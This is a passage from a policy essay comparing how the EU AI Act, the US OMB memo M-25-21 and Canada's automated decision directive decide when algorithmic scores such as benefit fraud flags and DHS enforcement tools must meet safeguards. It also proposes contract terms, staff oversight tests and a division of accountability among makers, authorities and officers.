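The Act still relies heavily on makers. The maker's stated purpose is the one that counts, so the seller of a fraud score could say that it only picks claims for checking and does not judge eligibility. That would be a weak distinction for a tool that finds overpayments, because Annex III also covers reducing and reclaiming benefits. Makers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption, although Article 6 requires them to document their reasons and register the tool. The guidelines are also only a draft, and the European Commission accepts in a companion text, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), that they are not binding and that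 only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The American "principal basis" test

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for US federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, applies its safeguards only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB adds in a footnote that agencies can use AI in a sensitive area without its output being a principal basis for a decision or action.

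The test therefore depends on how much the output contributes to a decision, and the agency that wants to use the tool makes that judgement. Some uses, including many in law enforcement, are presumed to be high-impact. An official can overcome the presumption by sending a written determination to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

The Office of Personnel Management oversees federal hiring. Its director, Kupor (2026), told agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* to apply the test by looking at what actually justifies a decision. If an official reads the application and bases the reasons for the decision on it, an AI summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials merely ratify the output, the output is a principal basis, regardless of their formal role. A score that nobody can trace to the hiring criteria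 and the applicant's answers is likely to be a principal basis even when an official certifies it, because no independent record supports it.

On this reading, a score falls under the rules if its workings are secret. A benefits authority that cannot see the maker's weights cannot trace what a flag is based on, so the flag would be a principal basis for demanding documents from the 250 flagged claimants. The flag would not be a principal basis for stopping a benefit if the officer had read those documents and relied on them. But Kupor's memo covers only hiring, creates no enforceable rights, and gives way to M-25-21 if the two conflict. Its main aim is to get agencies to use more AI.

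### Homeland Security's reading of the test

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US border control and immigration enforcement, has used the test to exclude many of its tools. Its January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses of AI as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not high-impact". The usual reason was that the AI only played a supporting role, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

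One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it may want to deport. The department's entry, which the website DHS AI Explorer reproduces, describes the output as leads that include addresses extracted by AI. Officers review the leads and decide which to act on. The department concluded that ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs were "limited to normalized address data". Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* reports that ELITE also relies on "confidence scores", or estimates of probability.

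The department may have assessed only the AI component. M-25-21 applies to the functions that use AI, not to the whole system around them, so an agency can assess the software that extracts addresses separately from the list of leads that officers see. The EU's draft guidelines would instead consider the combined system. An address also matters when officers use it to decide where to look for someone.

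*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, September 2026) criticises the Department of Homeland Security for using human review to escape the safeguards. Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that people cannot judge an output independently once they have seen it. One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that notifies border agents when it detects a person. The department explained that the AI "merely alerts" them. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

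The tower example is stronger than the general argument. If every output an official saw were a principal basis, the word "principal" would mean nothing. The judge in Dane County, for example, saw recommendations but was not much influenced by them. Sending agents somewhere, however, is a separate decision from arresting someone. An alert can be the main reason for sending them even if they then decide for themselves whether to make an arrest, just as a flag can be the main reason for reviewing a claim but not for stopping the benefit. An agency that considers only the final decision will overlook these earlier ones. An analysis of the same phrase in the Biden administration's rules, published in the online law and policy journal Just Security, concluded that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor, not the predominant one.

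The Department of Homeland Security has classified some of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, including Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. Froude therefore overstates the case by writing that the department has declined to classify these tools that way. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 35 high-impact uses in law enforcement. But the label did not guarantee the safeguards. In January, ICE was already using Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment or a way for people to appeal.

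Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the tool. DHS did not publish its updated AI inventory until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that made the tools harder to scrutinise. The department reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had listed earlier. ICE moved a licence plate reader, in use since September 2025, back to "pilot" status, and M-25-21 exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration.

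ICE had also retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate immigrants living in the community from one to five on their risk of absconding. This was an intermediate score in the ordinary sense, and the department had classed it as high-impact.

### Canada's broader test

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make an administrative decision or help an official make one, regardless of how much a score contributes. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a score that an officer sees before making the final decision, such as an estimate of the probability of fraud. Sorting applications by a rule in legislation, such as an age limit, falls outside the directive because it replaces no judgment. The directive applies whatever the technique, so it can cover a simple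 points table as well as machine learning.

Unlike the American memo, the directive covers pilots that affect real people. But it applies only to tools that departments developed or bought after April 2020 and older tools they have significantly modified, and it excludes some bodies, such as the tax agency. The immigration department developed Chinook in 2018, so the directive covers that tool only if the department has significantly modified it since.

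A test this broad could create a great deal of paperwork for departments over harmless tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* limits that burden by making the duties depend on the result of an impact assessment.

| | EU AI Act | US memo M-25-21 | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a score under the rules | Its purpose is on the Act's list | It is a principal basis for a significant decision | An official sees it while making an administrative decision |
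| Effect of a human reviewer | None | None by itself, but an independent review can show that the score was not a principal basis | None |
| Who first decides whether the rules apply | The maker | The agency | The department |
| Likely result for a benefit fraud score | Covered, if finding overpayments counts as a listed use | Depends on how officers use it | Covered |
| Easiest way out | Describing the purpose narrowly | Calling the score supporting information | Keeping a tool from before April 2020 |

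### What the AI Act requires of each side

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for tools on the Annex III list, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported both dates when they were still proposals.

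The maker will have to manage the tool's risks, use suitable training data, test the tool and write technical documentation. The maker's instructions to the authority must state how accurate the tool is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. In an EU country, a committee like Cherwell's should then no longer have to approve a tool without knowing its error rate.

Article 14 also requires makers to design the tool so that people can oversee it. Officials must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or override a score, and stop the system. A tool that let officers raise a claimant's score but never lower it would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. But for most tools on the list, makers check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the tool before sale.

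The authority must follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor how the tool performs. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell people that a high-risk tool is helping to make decisions about them.

An authority can also take on the maker's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that this happens if an organisation puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk tool or substantially modifies it. Giving a tool a new, high-risk purpose can have the same effect. Louisiana turned a tool for assigning prisoners to courses into a test for parole. A European authority that did something similar might have to answer for the tool as if it had built it.

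Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the authority when it bases a decision on a high-risk tool's output, the decision significantly affects them, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The woman whose benefit an officer stopped would learn that software had picked her for review and what the officer thought her papers showed. She would probably not learn from this alone that four recorded addresses had raised her score. But once she knew a score existed, she could use data protection law to ask what data had gone into it.

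M-25-21 puts most of the work on the agency. The agency must test a high-impact tool before use, and if it has no access to the model, it must run its own queries or send the vendor test data. Somebody in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024) also makes one person responsible. An assistant deputy minister or another named senior official must complete the impact assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use. This resembles Thompson's proposal to name in advance the people who must oversee a process.

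### Terms to settle before buying

An authority needs the maker's help for much of this, and it has the most power to insist on that help before signing the contract. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found in April 2025 that DHS had developed only 5% of its AI uses entirely in-house. DHS reported information about model performance for only 16% of the contracted ones. M-25-21 encourages agencies to record where training data came from and to keep testing tools after purchase, but does not require them to put this in their contracts.

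The authority should first secure a contract that lets it test the model on its own cases and lets an independent expert inspect the weights and training data in confidence. South Wales Police lost *Bridges* partly because they could not get such information from the maker. If a maker refuses even confidential inspection, the authority should find out before it commits to buying the model.

The authority also needs to be told when the model changes. Suppose the maker retrains it, and the number of claimants above the same cut-off rises from 250 to 330. If 72 of the 330 were overpaid, the share of correct flags falls from 28% to 22%, but the officers' instructions still give the old figure. The contract should let the authority keep the old version until it has tested the new one. OMB's useful definition of a "significant modification" includes changes that make earlier evaluations, training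 or documentation misleading.

Records should include the model version, the score and the cut-off for each case. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, because people may learn about a score only years later, as happened to the Austrian man who asked a credit agency for his data. An authority should keep the records for as long as someone can appeal or sue. It should also have the right to copy them if the maker leaves the market, as TransUnion did.

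An indemnity is the maker's promise to reimburse the authority for certain losses. It gives the claimant no new right to damages, but the authority can pay her first and then recover the money from the maker. It makes sense for hidden faults in the model, though not for a cut-off that the authority chose. Its value depends on how much of the loss the maker has agreed to cover. If a fault costs 250 claimants £1,000 each and the maker has limited its liability to a year's fees of £40,000, the authority must pay the remaining £210,000 itself.

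Several councils buying together would have more influence over a large supplier than one small council, and they could share the cost of the expert. Each council would still have to test the tool on its own claimants.

### Showing that oversight works

The AI Act requires public bodies to describe their human oversight before they use a high-risk tool, but not to produce evidence that officials can catch its mistakes. Green would make this evidence a condition of using the tool. The agency would first have to justify in writing why the tool belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, and would give other tools a smaller role the more a decision calls for individual discretion and the less trustworthy the tool is.

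The agency would then have to run experiments, first with members of the public and later with the officials who would use the tool. It could adopt the tool only if the results suggested that officials could oversee it and would make better decisions with it. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

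The experiments with members of the public are the weakest part of the plan. Green values them because they are quick and carry little risk, but studies have found less automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks than among online workers. An authority could test its own staff instead. For example, ten benefits officers could each review 50 old files for which the authority already knows the right answer. A computer would randomly select which files show a flag, and many of the flags would be deliberately wrong. At 20 minutes a file, the test would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. If the officers wrongly stop more benefits when they see a flag, the authority has a reason not to rely on their oversight.

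Such a test would miss habits that develop over months, and officers may be more careful when they know somebody is watching. Green therefore wants agencies to continue monitoring after adoption, including by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The value of elected members' approval depends on the information they receive. If members saw the results of a staff test, they could at least ask why officers had failed to clear so many wrongly flagged people.

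A bill from the UK's House of Lords would impose some of the same duties without requiring experiments. According to Shoosmiths, public authorities would have to publish a risk assessment before using an AI system, keep automatic logs, and ensure that the final decision-maker can challenge the output. Authorities could use only systems open to scrutiny, which might exclude many secret scores. Shoosmiths thinks the bill is unlikely to progress without government support.

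### Duties for the thousand claimants

The table shows one way to divide these duties for the authority with 1,000 claimants. This division draws on all three sets of rules and on Green, and it requires more than any of them does.

| When | Who | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Maker | State what the score predicts, and report wrong flags and missed overpayments for each cut-off and group | An independent expert with confidential access |
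| Before signing | The authority's buyer | Secure access, notice of changes, records and an indemnity | The authority's lawyers |
| Before first use | A named senior official | Choose the cut-off and publish the reasons | An elected committee |
| Before first use | The same senior official | Test whether officers clear people whom the tool wrongly flags | A reviewer from outside the project |
| For each claim | Benefits officer | Read the file and give reasons that do not rest on the flag alone | A supervisor, and a tribunal if the claimant appeals |
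| When a benefit stops | Authority | Tell the claimant about the flag and the data that raised her score | The data protection regulator or a court |
| Every three months | Authority | Recheck a random sample of followed, overridden and unflagged claims | An outside auditor |
| Before the model changes | Maker, then the senior official | Give notice, then repeat the tests | The independent expert |

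The senior official who prefers the looser cut-off would have to explain why finding 20 more overpayments justifies 135 more wrong flags. Nobody had to explain this when the authority used the maker's default setting. The full list would be excessive for a tool used only to choose whom to telephone, and an authority could reasonably leave out the staff test in that case. It should still measure the error rate, because otherwise it could not tell whether the calls were worth making.

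### When everyone has a share of the duty

Dividing the work among so many people could recreate the problem of many hands. Each could produce a completed form, and the woman whose benefit was stopped could still have no answer. Something like this may have happened at DHS. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told FedScoop that several people seemed to be checking the inventory in different ways and all signing off on it.

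Separate duties help when each one covers a different mistake. If the model wrongly counts one late report twice, the maker must explain why its tests did not find the fault. The senior official answers for the cut-off, and the benefits officer answers for misreading the woman's papers. A tribunal or auditor can then question each about the part they controlled, as Thompson recommends.

It is harder to decide who answers for a mistake that falls between two duties. Suppose the maker tested its model on clean records and the authority's database is accurate, but the link between the database and the model merges people with the same name. This is how the woman ended up with four addresses. The maker and the authority can each prove that they did what the table requires of them.

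The default rule should therefore be that the authority answers to the claimant for anything that goes wrong, whoever caused it. The authority holds the legal power to decide, can refuse to use the tool, and can recover money from the maker afterwards. The claimant should not have to work out whether the authority or the maker made the mistake before anyone will deal with her complaint.

Someone independent also has to do the checking. DHS decided for itself which of its tools were high-impact, and makers will largely assess themselves under the AI Act. In Bovens's terms, neither DHS nor the makers have to justify their judgements to a forum unless a regulator, a court or an auditor examines them.

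### When the tool has already passed its tests

Early checks could also make officers less careful. An officer who hears that an expert has inspected the model and a committee has approved it may assume that its flags are right. Green cites research suggesting that automation can weaken people's sense of control and responsibility. Albright's study of bail judges suggests that officials may also follow a recommendation to avoid blame. An officially approved tool would give them more protection from it.

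How carefully officers check a flag probably depends a lot on what they are told about the tool. "The council has approved this tool" encourages them to trust the flag, while "72% of these flags are wrong" encourages them to read the file. Both statements could be true of the looser cut-off. The authority could measure the effect in its staff test by giving each message to half the officers and comparing how many wrongly flagged people each group clears.

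The earlier duties do not replace the officer's own, which weakens the objection. As the table shows, the officer still has to read each file and defend the reasons for the decision. Green would reduce, but not remove, officials' accountability when an agency gives them an unsuitable tool or expects them to catch mistakes that people cannot reasonably catch. The officer who misread the woman's papers would still have to account for that, but not for the four addresses if they never appeared on the screen.
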